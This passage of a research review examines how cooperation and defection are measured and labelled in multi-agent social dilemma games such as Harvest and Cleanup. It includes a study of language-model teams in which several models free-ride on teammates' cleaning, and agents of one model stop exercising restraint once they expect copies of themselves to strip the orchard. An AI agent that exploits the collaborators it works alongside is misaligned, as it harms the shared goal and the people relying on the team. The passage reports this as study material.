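| 3 | 2 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 2% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| 0 | 5 | 0% | 0 |

A full patch has no room to grow more apples, so taking the first two speeds up growth, while taking the third and fourth slows it down. Taking the last apple lowers growth by only 0.02 apples per step, less than taking the third or fourth does, but it is the only loss the patch can't recover from. A patch with one apple gets back to three in about 67 steps on average if everyone leaves it alone.

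Over a whole episode, a player that holds back can have a higher harvesting rate than one that doesn't. A player that strips the patch at once eats 5 apples, while one that stops at three and then takes only new growth eats about 102 in 1,000 steps. At its most efficient, the group that Perolat and colleagues trained also ran out of apples, about 500 steps into the episode.

The harm also depends on how many others are eating. The plus-shaped patch can supply about one apple every ten steps. One player can take that much indefinitely, but if five players each try to take that much, they will soon strip the patch. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, groups of two to four players sustained good harvests in Commons Harvest, but the total harvest collapsed in groups of five to seven. In experiments by Perolat and colleagues, a lone player learned to harvest sustainably.

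The danger point also differs between versions of the game. *SocialJax*, by Guo, Shi and colleagues, sets the regrowth chances at 2.5%, 0.5% and 0.1%. At those rates, the patch with one apple needs more than 300 steps to get back to three, so leaving the last apple helps the group much less.

### Apples from sparse patches

A better measure would weight each apple by how many other apples remain around it. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) wrote that Harvest has no clear measure of prosocial behaviour and used an approximation. For each apple a player eats, they count the other apples within two squares, up to three. The player's total is the sum of these counts, with earlier apples weighted less.

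The score was used to build imitators, agents that lose reward when their total differs from that of a selfish co-player. If the selfish player starts taking apples from sparse patches, the imitators soon do the same, and everyone, including the selfish player, ends up with less. Groups of one selfish learner and four imitators collected more apples, over a longer part of the episode, than groups of selfish learners, so the approximation was good enough to teach a group to preserve its apples.

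*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp et al., 2020) uses a version of Harvest with clearly separate patches and calls the last apple in a patch "endangered". The paper's abstention score is 1 for a player that eats no endangered apples, and it falls as the player eats more of them or eats them earlier in the episode. Timing matters because taking an apple on the final step prevents no future growth.

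Their players had a built-in preference for how rewards should be split, which the researchers expressed as an angle from 0° (everything for oneself) to 90° (everything for others). In one well-performing population of 30 players, the abstention score was about 0.065 higher for each additional 10°. This is some evidence that the score reflects a real disposition, since the researchers knew each player's angle in advance.

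The table below shows these and other measures for four invented policies. Each policy runs alone on the plus-shaped patch for 1,000 steps, and walking takes no time.

| Policy | Apples eaten | Average neighbours per apple (maximum 3) | Endangered apples eaten | Average step of eating | Apples left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip the patch | 5 | 1.8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Always leave one | 24 | 1.2 | 0 | 420 | 1 |
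| Always leave three | 102 | 3.0 | 0 | 490 | 3 |
| Never eat | 0 | – | 0 | – | 5 |

The player that always leaves one apple has a perfect abstention score but gets less than a quarter of what the patch could yield. The player that strips the patch has a higher average number of neighbours, because it eats its first few apples while the patch is nearly full. The player that never eats would score zero, the lowest possible score, on the running total that Eccles and colleagues used.

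If four players sharing a patch take one apple each and a fifth takes the last, only the fifth loses abstention points. Counting neighbours spreads the blame more fairly, but it can miss apples that link one patch to another, because an apple can have three neighbours and still be the only link. Hughes and colleagues point out that a sustainable policy has to avoid eating these linking apples.

### How long the apples last

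An experimenter can measure how long the supply of apples lasts instead of judging each apple. Perolat and colleagues define sustainability as the average step at which a player collects its rewards, averaged over the players. Eccles and colleagues divide this by the length of the episode, so perfectly even harvesting gives 0.5. Their selfish learners scored 0.1, so they ate the average apple around step 100 of 1,000.

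For the three policies in the table that eat, this measure gives the same ranking as their harvests. It works less well for an individual in a group. A patient player whose co-players strip the patch by step 50 has nothing to eat later, so its own average is low too. A high score doesn't prove restraint either, since the measure also rose when the players that Perolat and colleagues trained began tagging one another.

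Guo, Shi and colleagues count the apples remaining on the map. On their open map, players that learned from their own rewards left about 1 apple, while players that learned from the group's total reward left about 24 and had a return of about 420. Players with a 90° preference left about 38, but their return was about 255. Guo, Shi and colleagues explain that such players may leave apples for others to eat, and that in extreme cases nobody eats any and the count stays high. The count is useful for detecting a stripped commons, but above some level, a higher count can just mean that the group is wasting apples.

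### River time, cleaning shots and waste removed

Cleanup offers three obvious measures of contribution: time spent in the river, cleaning shots fired, and waste removed. Time in the river reflects what a player gives up, since the apples are elsewhere, but a player can stand there without cleaning. Counting shots measures activity, but includes shots that hit no waste. Most published scores count results. Hughes and colleagues count waste cells cleaned, Eccles and colleagues give one point per action that removes waste, and McKee and colleagues measure the pollution removed. A shot that clears two cells therefore scores one point under Eccles and colleagues' measure and two under McKee and colleagues', and a shot fired outside the river scores nothing under any of the three.

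Measuring cleaning by the waste removed can be unfair to a player that tries and fails. Guo, Fang and colleagues give the record of one language-model agent in their hidden-rules version of Cleanup. In its first trial, the agent ate 10 apples, spent 15 steps in or beside the river and fired 8 times, but cleared no waste. Its contribution by this measure was the same as that of a player that never left the orchard, although it had been testing tools.

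The amount of waste a player can remove also depends on the other players. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, a new piece of waste appears with a 50% chance on each step, or about 500 pieces in a 1,000-step episode. If a faster player reaches the river first, a player that is willing to clean may find little waste left.

As with apples, the value of a cleaned tile depends on the state of the resource. Cleaning does not increase apple growth until pollution falls below the level at which apples can grow, or after growth has reached its maximum. In *SocialJax*, it takes at least three cooperators to clean the river enough for apples to grow, so two players could clean for the whole episode and produce no apples.

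Teams can also clean about the same amount and get very different returns. Players in *SocialJax* that learned from the group's total reward cleaned about 110 tiles and had a return of about 970. Players that shared rewards but gave more weight to their own cleaned about 107 tiles and had a return of about 1,780. *SocialJax* suggests that a fully shared reward makes it harder for players to learn which of their actions helped. Cleaning was still necessary, since purely selfish learners cleaned about 9 tiles and had a return of roughly zero.

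Totals can also hide differences in timing. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, both the policies labelled cooperative and those labelled defecting tended to clean the river, but the cooperative ones usually started when pollution was lower. McKee and colleagues found that players with a stronger preference for others' rewards removed more pollution and left for the river while more apples were still in view. An experimenter could measure this timing by recording how polluted the river is each time a player starts to clean.

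### Eight language models in two games

The largest recent test of these measures on language models is *OpenSocialJax*, in which Guo, Fang and colleagues had eight models play new versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Three were closed models (GPT-6-Luna, GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5) and five were open (Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-4B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-5.3-Flash). In the main experiment, teams of five copies of the same model each played five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and hidden rules. The experimenters repeated this with three random seeds, each giving a different map and rules.

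At every step, each agent received a text description of the squares it could see and replied with one action. Agents couldn't talk to one another or see each other's scores. Their instructions defined an agent's score by the apples it ate itself and, in Cleanup, included a note that cleaning helps everyone. Agents received cooperative or selfish roles only in a separate test. Between trials, each agent kept a record of the rules it had discovered and a short list of lessons it had written for itself.

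Cleaning is more complicated here than in ordinary Cleanup. Waste comes in five colours and three shades, and players must turn dark waste medium, then light, before they can clear it. They make a cleaning tool by picking up two basic tools in the right order. Only 7 of the 16 possible sequences have any effect, and most of those work on just one colour or shade.

To measure how widely a team shares the cleaning, Guo, Fang and colleagues use the effective number of cleaners:

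effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)

where each s is one agent's share of the waste tiles that the team cleared. If all five do equal work, each share is 0.2, the squares add up to 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, and the effective number is 5. If one agent does 60% and the others 10% each, the squares add up to 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.4, and the number is 2.5. If one agent does everything, it is 1.

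The number of agents involved in cleaning fell over the five trials for nearly every model, including Claude Opus 5.5, which kept the most agents involved.

### Free-riding or division of labour?

A falling number means that fewer agents do most of the cleaning, but this isn't necessarily bad for the group. Eccles and colleagues note that the policies with the highest total return in Cleanup have some players cleaning while others eat. In one of the successful groups that Hughes and colleagues trained, two of the five players did most of the cleaning. But the number also falls when some agents stop contributing, and it can't distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the agents' shares of the cleaning. This example with invented numbers illustrates the problem.

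| | Tiles cleared by each agent | Team total | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal work | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Division of labour | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Free-riding | 18, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 30 | 2.5 |

The team's total cleaning separates the second row from the third. Returns are a further check: a team that clears fewer tiles might just be timing its cleaning better, but then its returns should still be high. Guo, Fang and colleagues compared the second trial with the fifth, leaving out the first because agents were still learning how to make the tools.

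Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high level, though Claude's cleaning declined slightly, and their returns held steady or rose, which fits division of labour. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned noticeably less in later trials and earned less, which fits free-riding. GLM-5.3-Flash fits neither pattern well, since its cleaning declined only slightly but its returns fell. One of its agents planned to clear part of the river in the third trial but cleared nothing. Qwen3.5-4B, the weakest model, cleaned more over time as it learned to make the tools.

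Ignorance probably doesn't explain why the four models cleaned less. Agents learned nearly all the tools they would ever know in the first two trials, and they could still see the record of those tools afterward. Their notes also suggest free-riding. A GPT-6-Sol agent noted that it had eaten 44 apples in the second trial, up from 12 in the first, by harvesting while others cleaned. Guo, Fang and colleagues suggest that because agents see only their own rewards, they credit harvesting for a good trial and overlook the cleaning that made it possible. But a Claude agent noted which teammates were lightening the waste and decided its role was to clear what they left behind.

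The effective number can make this kind of teamwork look as if one member did all the cleaning, because it counts only tiles that an agent clears completely. In the second trial of one GPT-6-Sol team, an agent saw one teammate clear 12 light tiles, another turn 11 medium tiles light, and a third turn 4 dark tiles medium. If only cleared tiles count, the first teammate did all the work that the agent saw, and the effective number is 1. If every useful change counts equally, the shares are 12, 11 and 4 out of 27, and the effective number is about 2.6.

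A team can also have a high total while dividing the work and apples unfairly. In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent cleared 49 tiles, spent 114 steps in or beside the river and ate nothing, while a teammate ate 39 apples without firing or entering the river. Even if that team's total had stayed high in every trial, most people would hesitate to call the teammate a cooperator. A full-time cleaner in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* also ate no apples, but the players there had agreed to share rewards, so it received part of the reward from the apples others ate.

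It therefore helps to check how evenly the returns are spread. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average return in Cleanup and one of the most even distributions, so it's unlikely that a few agents were cleaning all the time while the rest ate. GPT-6-Sol's returns were just as even but much lower, so an even distribution alone doesn't show that a team is cooperating.

### Every team exhausted the orchard

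In the new version of Harvest, Guo, Fang and colleagues measure the orchard's lifetime, the step at which someone eats the last apple. Every team exhausted its orchard before the end of the trial. Eating the last apple is harmless on the final step, when there is no future growth to lose, but most teams did it early and didn't improve with experience. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive much longer because its agents worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow. After its first trial, one agent wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch," which is also the best rule for the plus-shaped patch.

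Claude's agents earned an average of 13.5 points each, against 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the other models. Restraint doesn't explain the whole difference, because apples in this version are worth different amounts depending on their colour and ripeness. Claude averaged 0.84 points per apple, compared with 0.61 to 0.73 for the others. Dividing points by points per apple gives about 16 apples for each Claude agent and about 14 for each of the others, so most of Claude's lead came from picking apples when they were worth the most. Restraint and timing overlap, since an apple that a player leaves to ripen also helps its neighbours regrow, and the return alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

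Claude's agents didn't sustain their restraint. Their orchards survived longest in the second trial and for less time in later trials. From the third trial on, almost all of the agents concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile because the others, all copies of the same model, would strip the patches anyway.

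## Can a policy be labelled by what it was trained, forced or told to do?

Experimenters often label a policy by its origin rather than by scoring beams, apples or waste as it plays and interpreting the scores. They call it cooperative because it learned in a gentle environment, because they blocked the selfish option, because they rewarded it for other players' success, or because they told it to care about the group. These labels are easy to apply and available before the first episode, but they are accurate only if the policy's origin actually produced the behaviour the label describes.

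### Mild and harsh training grounds

Leibo and colleagues labelled policies by their training conditions. In Gathering, they called policies cooperative if they were trained where apples regrew quickly and tagged players soon returned, and defecting if they were trained where apples were scarce and tagged players stayed out for a long time. In Wolfpack, the cooperative policies came from games with a wide capture radius and a large bonus for hunting together, and the defecting policies came from games with a narrow radius and a small bonus.

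The players' behaviour partly supported these labels, since beam use was low after mild training and high after harsh training. But behaviour also depended on the learner. Players with a larger neural network attacked more in Gathering and hunted alone less in Wolfpack, and players that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. Two policies trained in the same environment can therefore differ in aggression.

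A player trained where apples are plentiful may also never have faced a real choice. When apples return faster than one player can pick them, a rival doesn't reduce its harvest, and even the most far-sighted learners didn't learn to attack in that environment. Such a player probably won't shoot when apples are scarce either, but only because it never learned to. Leibo and colleagues accept something like this when they say their model covers only cooperation that arises "by habit".

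### Taking away the choice

Hughes and colleagues forced either cooperation or defection in each of their games by restricting what some players could do. In Harvest, they prevented some players from gathering apples in sparse areas, which made them cooperators. In Cleanup, they prevented some players from cleaning, which made them free-riders, and added a small group reward to encourage the rest to cooperate. They used the resulting policies to build Schelling diagrams, which showed that both games are social dilemmas.

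A constraint guarantees the behaviour it targets regardless of training, but it applies to only one of the two policy types. The defectors in Harvest were free to eat from sparse patches, and the cooperators in Cleanup had a working beam and a mild incentive to use it. Whether they did so still depended on what they learned.

Forced behaviour can also differ from what a player with the same motives would choose. If nobody in Cleanup can clean, nobody eats, so the payoff for universal defection is zero by construction. Selfish players who could clean might do just enough to get some apples, so forced free-riding can make universal defection look worse than it would be if players chose freely. In Harvest, a forced cooperator keeps sparing sparse patches even while its rivals strip them, whereas the Claude agents stopped doing so after two trials.

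### Paying a player for its partner's success

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, object that making cooperators by changing the environment takes a thorough understanding of the game, and that an experimenter can't always modify it. They changed the reward instead. In their two-player games, each player learns from

own reward + a × partner's reward

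where a, the player's "attitude", lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the player learns to maximize its own return, and at 1 it learns to maximize the pair's total. (Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a method that carries tit-for-tat over to Markov games, also gets its cooperative policy from training on summed rewards.) For Gathering, Wang and colleagues used a = 0 for the defecting policy and a = 0.5 for the cooperative one.

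Their second game, Apple-Pear, has one apple and one pear. The blue player gets 1 point for the apple and 0.5 for the pear, the red player gets the reverse, and each step subtracts 0.01 points. Cooperating means leaving the other player's favourite fruit alone. A single learner controlled both players and maximized a weighted sum of their rewards. Equal weights of 0.5 produced the cooperative policies. A weight of 0.75 on a player's own reward and 0.25 on its partner's produced that player's defecting policy.

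If we ignore the reward lost by walking, a learner with equal weights values the pear at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if blue takes it and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if red does, so blue leaves it. With weights of 0.75 on blue and 0.25 on red, the values are 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so blue takes it. Blue starts taking the pear when its weight passes two-thirds, so any weight between a half and two-thirds favours blue without making it defect.

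Training a separate policy for every degree of cooperation would take too much computing, so Wang and colleagues mixed the two they had:

mixed policy = w × cooperative policy + (1 − w) × defecting policy

At each step, the mixed policy's probability for an action is the weighted average of its probabilities under the cooperative and defecting policies. Wang and colleagues call the weight w the degree of cooperation, but stress that it only ranks policies. A policy at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3, but not twice as cooperative. In Gathering, for example, removing a player requires two hits. Suppose the defecting policy always fires twice in a row at a rival in range, and the cooperative policy never fires. An even mixture takes each shot with probability one-half, so it takes both only a quarter of the time.

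To check the ranking, Wang and colleagues had mixtures at eleven levels of w play one another. The pair's total reward rose as both players became more cooperative, but each player earned more against a given partner by becoming less cooperative. The mixtures behaved as their labels implied, at least on average.

### Reading the degree back from play

A player in these games can't see its opponent's w, so Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it from a sequence of observed game states. They used only sequences from the two original policies, labelled 1 for cooperative and 0 for defecting. For Gathering, they collected 4,000 sequences at each of four lengths, from 40 to 70 steps, half from each policy. For Apple-Pear, they used 10,000 sequences of three to eight steps. The network outputs the probability that a sequence came from the cooperative policy.

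Wang and colleagues then applied the network to mixtures, with w running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its output rose almost linearly with w in both games, so it could rank the mixtures correctly. They report accuracy as this near-linear fit, not as a percentage of correct answers.

Wang and colleagues also had to fit a separate line for each policy the observer might be using, because the same opponent produces different sequences against different players. They say the main clue in Gathering was how often a player fired the beam, so the network had learned something close to the beam-use rate, although nobody had programmed it to count beams.

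An agent did well when it used these estimates to play slightly more cooperatively than its opponent. Two such agents reached full cooperation even when both began as defectors. The estimates became less accurate when an opponent switched policies often.

The "true" degree in all these tests is w, which sets how the two original policies are mixed. An accurate estimate shows that the network recovered w, but not that w measures cooperation. The network would still assign a degree to a player that shoots only in self-defence, even though that player's policy isn't a mixture of the original two.

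### How much of its own reward can a player keep?

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* extends reward weights to larger groups and uses them to measure how severe a dilemma is. Each of n players keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. After this exchange, player i has

s × (own reward) + ((1 − s) ÷ (n − 1)) × (sum of the others' rewards)

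Here s is the share of their own reward that players keep. At s = 1 everyone is fully selfish, and at s = 1/n all n players receive the same amount, which is called a team reward. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share players can keep while each still prefers to cooperate. The higher s* is, the less sharing is needed to resolve the dilemma.

In the earlier public goods example, a fund triples contributions up to a certain level and doubles anything beyond it, and the four players split the proceeds equally. The table shows the effect of contributing one more dollar.

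| Part of the contribution | Contributor, before exchange | Each other player, before exchange | Contributor, after exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the level (tripled) | −$0.25 | +$0.75 | 0.75 − s |
| Beyond the level (doubled) | −$0.50 | +$0.50 | 0.50 − s |

In the first row, the contributor keeps a share s of its 25-cent loss and receives (1 − s) ÷ 3 of the 75-cent gain of each of the three others. Its net gain is −0.25s + 0.75(1 − s), or 0.75 − s. A player that keeps more than 75% of its reward therefore contributes nothing, one that keeps less than 50% contributes everything, and one in between contributes only up to the level. The self-interest level is 0.5 if only a full contribution counts as cooperation and 0.75 if a partial one does, so even this measure depends on a decision about what to call cooperative.

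The level can't be calculated this way for Harvest or Cleanup, so the experimenters estimated it by training. They counted a group as fully cooperative if its total reward matched that of a group trained on the team reward. First they trained selfish players, starting with one and adding others until the game was full. Then they lowered s in stages, training for 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps at each one, and repeated the whole process five times. Starting from selfish policies makes the test demanding, because if these turn cooperative at some value of s, policies from other starting points probably would too.

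The experimenters chose s* using Dunnett's test, a statistical method for comparing several groups with one reference group. The reference was the value of s with the highest average total reward, and they used the one-sided version of the test to check only whether each other value did worse. They took the largest s that was not significantly worse, with a p-value threshold of 0.1. The table shows the values around the estimates for the two seven-player games. The second column gives the weight a player puts on its own reward compared with that of any one co-player.

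| Share kept (s) | Weight on own reward | Commons Harvest, total (p) | Clean Up, total (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 times | 295 (0.01) | 3,646 (0.00) |
| 0.29 | 2.5 times | 540 (highest) | 4,173 (0.06) |
| 0.25 | 2 times | 510 (0.17) | 4,613 (highest) |
| 0.22 | 1.7 times | 524 (0.27) | 4,289 (0.20) |

The estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. This difference depends on the significance threshold. With the more common threshold of 0.05, Clean Up's result at 0.29 would no longer count as significantly worse, and both games would get the same range.

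The policies labelled "fully cooperative" are also only as good as what these learners managed to learn. In Commons Harvest, groups with a team reward still collected less than a single player did alone. They would have earned more if one player had harvested using its old solo policy while the other six stood in an empty corner.

In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, exchanging rewards didn't raise the group's total and slightly lowered it at low values of s. The total was highest when one of the five players defected, so the experimenters concluded that the game isn't a social dilemma under their definition, which requires every switch from defection to cooperation to raise the group's total.

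### Telling an agent which side it is on

An experimenter can label a language model's policy by the instructions the model is given. Guo and colleagues did this with copies of GPT-6-Luna to test whether their new versions of Cleanup and Harvest are social dilemmas. They told some copies to care about the whole group and to give up some of their own apples if that let the others eat more, adding: "The group's total matters more to you than your own score." They told the remaining copies to care only about their own score. The instructions were otherwise identical, the game rewarded each agent individually, and no agent knew the others' roles.

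The experiment used teams of five, with every number of cooperators from zero to five. Each kind of team played three episodes of five trials, with different agents taking the cooperative role in each episode. In Harvest, a defector earned more than a cooperator however many of the other four agents cooperated, so there was both fear and greed. In Cleanup there was greed, because a defector among four cooperators earned more than a member of a fully cooperative team. There was no fear, because a lone cooperator earned more than a defector in a team without cooperators. This is because apples grow only if somebody cleans, and the cleaner can eat some of them.

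That last result makes "defector" an awkward label. If an agent scores higher by cleaning alone than by joining four other defectors, one that cares only about its own score has a reason to clean, and Guo and colleagues didn't forbid it from doing so. A defector in this experiment is therefore an agent with a selfish goal, which may or may not clean, whereas a defector in the Cleanup experiment by Hughes and colleagues is a player that can't clean. The selfish instruction also adds little to the ordinary one, which already based each agent's score only on its own apples.

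An instruction is less likely than a constraint to produce the intended behaviour, because the agent has to work out how to follow it. An agent that is trying to help the group but hasn't found a working tool will clean no more than a free-rider. Counting the waste that each role removes would show how far the agents followed their instructions.

### Planning as a team

Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors locate cooperation in how a player arrives at its actions. In the model from *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, a cooperating player imagines a single "group-agent" that controls both players and maximizes

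w × (player 1's reward) + (1 − w) × (player 2's reward)

A cooperating player works out the best joint plan and then carries out its own part. A competing player instead maximizes its own reward, assuming the other player is doing the same. In other accounts, by contrast, each player cares about the joint reward but plans individually. Two such players could both step aside in a corridor, or both step forward, because neither plan includes what the other is supposed to do.

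After each round, a player infers the other's intention by comparing how likely the other's moves would be under the cooperative plan and under the competitive one. In a social dilemma, both players reaching their goals is evidence of cooperation, but it is weak evidence of their intentions in games where both could succeed by luck.

To test the model, the researchers had pairs of people play 30 rounds of a grid game for money, with about 50 pairs in each of four games. In the two social dilemmas, the model's predicted cooperation rates for each pair correlated with the observed rates at 0.96 and 0.97. Versions of the model that always cooperated or always competed reached at most 0.45. This supports the idea that people switch between two ways of planning. But the researchers counted a round as cooperative if both players reached a goal, so they were still using an outcome as a proxy for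 intention.

Joint planning and reward weights don't give the same labels. Wang and colleagues trained both players in Apple-Pear with the same formula as the group agent's, and with w = 0.75 they call the favoured player's policy defecting. Under the joint-planning account, that policy is half of a cooperative plan that gives one player more weight, as a boss and an employee might agree to do. The accounts differ on whether cooperation requires equal concern or only a shared plan.

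The planning test is also hard to apply to most trained players. A deep Q-network has no separate module for joint plans, so an experimenter would have to infer from its behaviour whether it was acting as if it had one.

### Idle teammates and too many cleaners

A team reward gives every player the group's goal, but it doesn't ensure that every player works towards it. Researchers call a player that stops contributing a lazy agent. Du and colleagues trace the problem to players' inability to tell how much they contributed to the joint reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field's problems, gives another reason. Once one player has learned something useful, its partner's experiments may disrupt it, which discourages the partner from exploring, and the partner may end up doing nothing.

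Wang and colleagues found that when one learner controls both players in Apple-Pear and puts no weight on one player's reward, that player always avoids fruit. Judged by the weights alone, it is the most generous player possible, since only its partner's reward counts. They call this policy meaningless and kept the weights between 0.1 and 0.9 to avoid it.

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, note that a team can learn to solve its task while some members contribute nothing. To find these lazy agents, they estimated whether each agent's observations were causally related to the team's reward, and they penalized agents whose observations weren't. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes the same problem as persistent in teams of language models.

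A team reward can also produce more helpers than is best for the group. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), six players in Cleanup learned from different mixes of their own reward, their two-person team's reward and the whole group's reward. When they learned only from the group's reward, they most often settled into four cleaners and two apple pickers. The cleaners received a share of what the pickers ate, so they had little reason to learn picking. With a 20% weight on their own reward, two cleaned and four picked, and the group earned 33% more. A follow-up, *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023), found three cleaners and three pickers under the fully shared reward, which was also worse than the best split.

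### Selfish players that help

Selfish training doesn't reliably produce defectors either. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes one recorded group of seven players in Clean Up after the first phase of training, when every player still kept its whole reward. Three of them began the episode by cleaning the river, left when apples appeared, and came back when pollution had stopped apples from growing. They had learned that some cleaning increased their own reward.

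Groups trained with the same value of s could also perform very differently. In Commons Harvest, groups whose members kept 46% of their own rewards averaged 208 apples in total, with a standard deviation of 231 across the five runs.

Externality Mushrooms is the clearest example of players with the same motive behaving differently. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the player who eats it, a green one gives 2 points split among everyone, and eating either makes more of the same colour grow. A player alone gets the full 2 points for a green mushroom, so it learns to eat them. With five players, its share is only 0.4, less than it would get from a red one. But the others will also eat the new green mushrooms that grow, and it gets a share of each. Players that first trained alone and then gained co-players one at a time kept eating green mushrooms, and so earned more than players that trained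 in the full group from the start, which ate almost only red ones. The experimenters used the first kind as cooperators and the second as defectors, although both had trained entirely on their own rewards.

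## Can a policy be labelled by its effect on everyone's payoffs?

Selfish training sometimes produces players that help one another, and training on a shared reward sometimes produces players that do nothing. An experimenter could therefore ignore how a policy was trained and label it only by its effect on the players' returns. One definition calls policies cooperative if together they earn the largest possible total. A looser definition calls a policy cooperative if it could reach that total with a suitable partner. A third says that a player defects if it gains from a change that leaves the group worse off. All three label policies as expected in simple matrix games, but they produce some surprising labels in Cleanup.

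### The largest possible total

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, define cooperative policies in a two-player game as a pair, π₁ and π₂, that maximizes

V₁(s, π₁, π₂) + V₂(s, π₁, π₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the two players' long-term values from the starting state s. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the total is 6 if both players cooperate, 4 if one defects and 2 if both do, so the definition picks out mutual cooperation. The experimenter needs no behavioural measure and no threshold.

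Lerer and Peysakhovich then call a game a social dilemma if no cooperative pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching alone. This excludes Stag Hunt, because two stag hunters have no reason to switch. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) also defines cooperation by the largest total payoff, but tests for a dilemma with the price of anarchy, which is the largest total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. Any ratio above 1 counts as a dilemma. In Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 1, 0 and 3, two stag hunters earn 8 in total and two hare hunters earn 2, so the ratio is 4. Stag Hunt is therefore a social dilemma under the second test but not the first, even though both papers define cooperation the same way.

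Researchers can also use the price of anarchy to study a game without labelling anyone's moves. In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) trained players to reduce an estimate of it. They say they had in mind environments where meanings such as "cooperation" and "defection" "are not easily extracted or do not exist".

The main practical difficulty is finding the largest total payoff. Nobody can calculate it for Harvest or Cleanup, so experimenters train players on the summed reward and hope they get close. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) did this with seven players in Cleanup in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*. The group's harvest levelled off at about 40 apples per episode, while a group trained on a different objective reached about 120, so the first group was far from maximizing the total. An experimenter who labels policies by their training would call the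 first group's policies cooperative, but they don't meet Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition.

### Who gets the total?

The sum of payoffs also doesn't show how they are divided among the players. When Gemp and colleagues trained five players to maximize the group's total in Cleanup, the result was always two players cleaning and three eating. With their own method, in which players learn how much weight to give one another's rewards, the players took turns and everyone earned something.

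The division was more extreme in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. Only two of the seven players trained on the sum learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was close to 0.8. For seven players, the coefficient ranges from 0, when everyone eats the same amount, to about 0.86, when one player eats everything.

Proportional fairness, the sum of the logarithms of the players' returns, did better as an objective. Going from 1 apple to 2 raises it by as much as going from 50 to 100, so it gives the most weight to players who have little. All seven players trained this way ate similar amounts. This shows that these learners found good policies more easily when the objective gave more weight to players who were falling behind. It doesn't show that a fair split produces more apples than the best unequal one, since no policies can beat the ones that truly maximize the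 total. Episodes also lasted only 100 steps, so starting near the apples mattered a lot.

Lerer and Peysakhovich accept that people care about distribution. They chose the sum because they study symmetric games, where it seems natural, and they note that a designer could replace it. But reasonable people could choose different replacements. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two players who want to attend a concert together. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing.

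| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| A shared coin toss decides | 3, 1.5 on average | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Choosing Bach maximises the total payoff, choosing Stravinsky maximises the worse-off player's payoff, and tossing a coin maximises the product of the players' expected payoffs. All three standards treat the players equally, so a player who insists on any of these outcomes can claim to be cooperating.

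### Could some partner make it work?

Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition applies to a pair of policies, but experimenters often want to label one player's policy. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) defines a policy as cooperative if it would earn the largest possible total payoff with at least one partner policy, and as uncooperative otherwise.

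They developed this for Stag Hunt, where it works well. In one of their versions of the game, two stag hunters get 40 each, two hare hunters get 20 each, and in a mixed pair the hare hunter gets 30 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag is cooperative because it reaches the maximum total payoff of 80 with another stag hunter. Hunting hare is uncooperative because its best total is 40. A stag hunter that gets nothing because its partner hunted hare is still cooperative, which seems right, since the failure wasn't its fault.

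Under this definition, however, a free-rider in Cleanup can count as cooperative. This is an inference from the definition, not a result that Nguyen and colleagues report, and the numbers below are invented. Suppose two players each choose one of three policies: only harvesting, only cleaning, or alternating, which wastes time on walking. Each cell gives the row player's return, then the partner's.

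| | Partner harvests | Partner cleans | Partner alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harvest** | 0, 0 | 100, 0 | 50, 20 |
| **Clean** | 0, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 60 |
| **Alternate** | 20, 50 | 60, 0 | 40, 40 |

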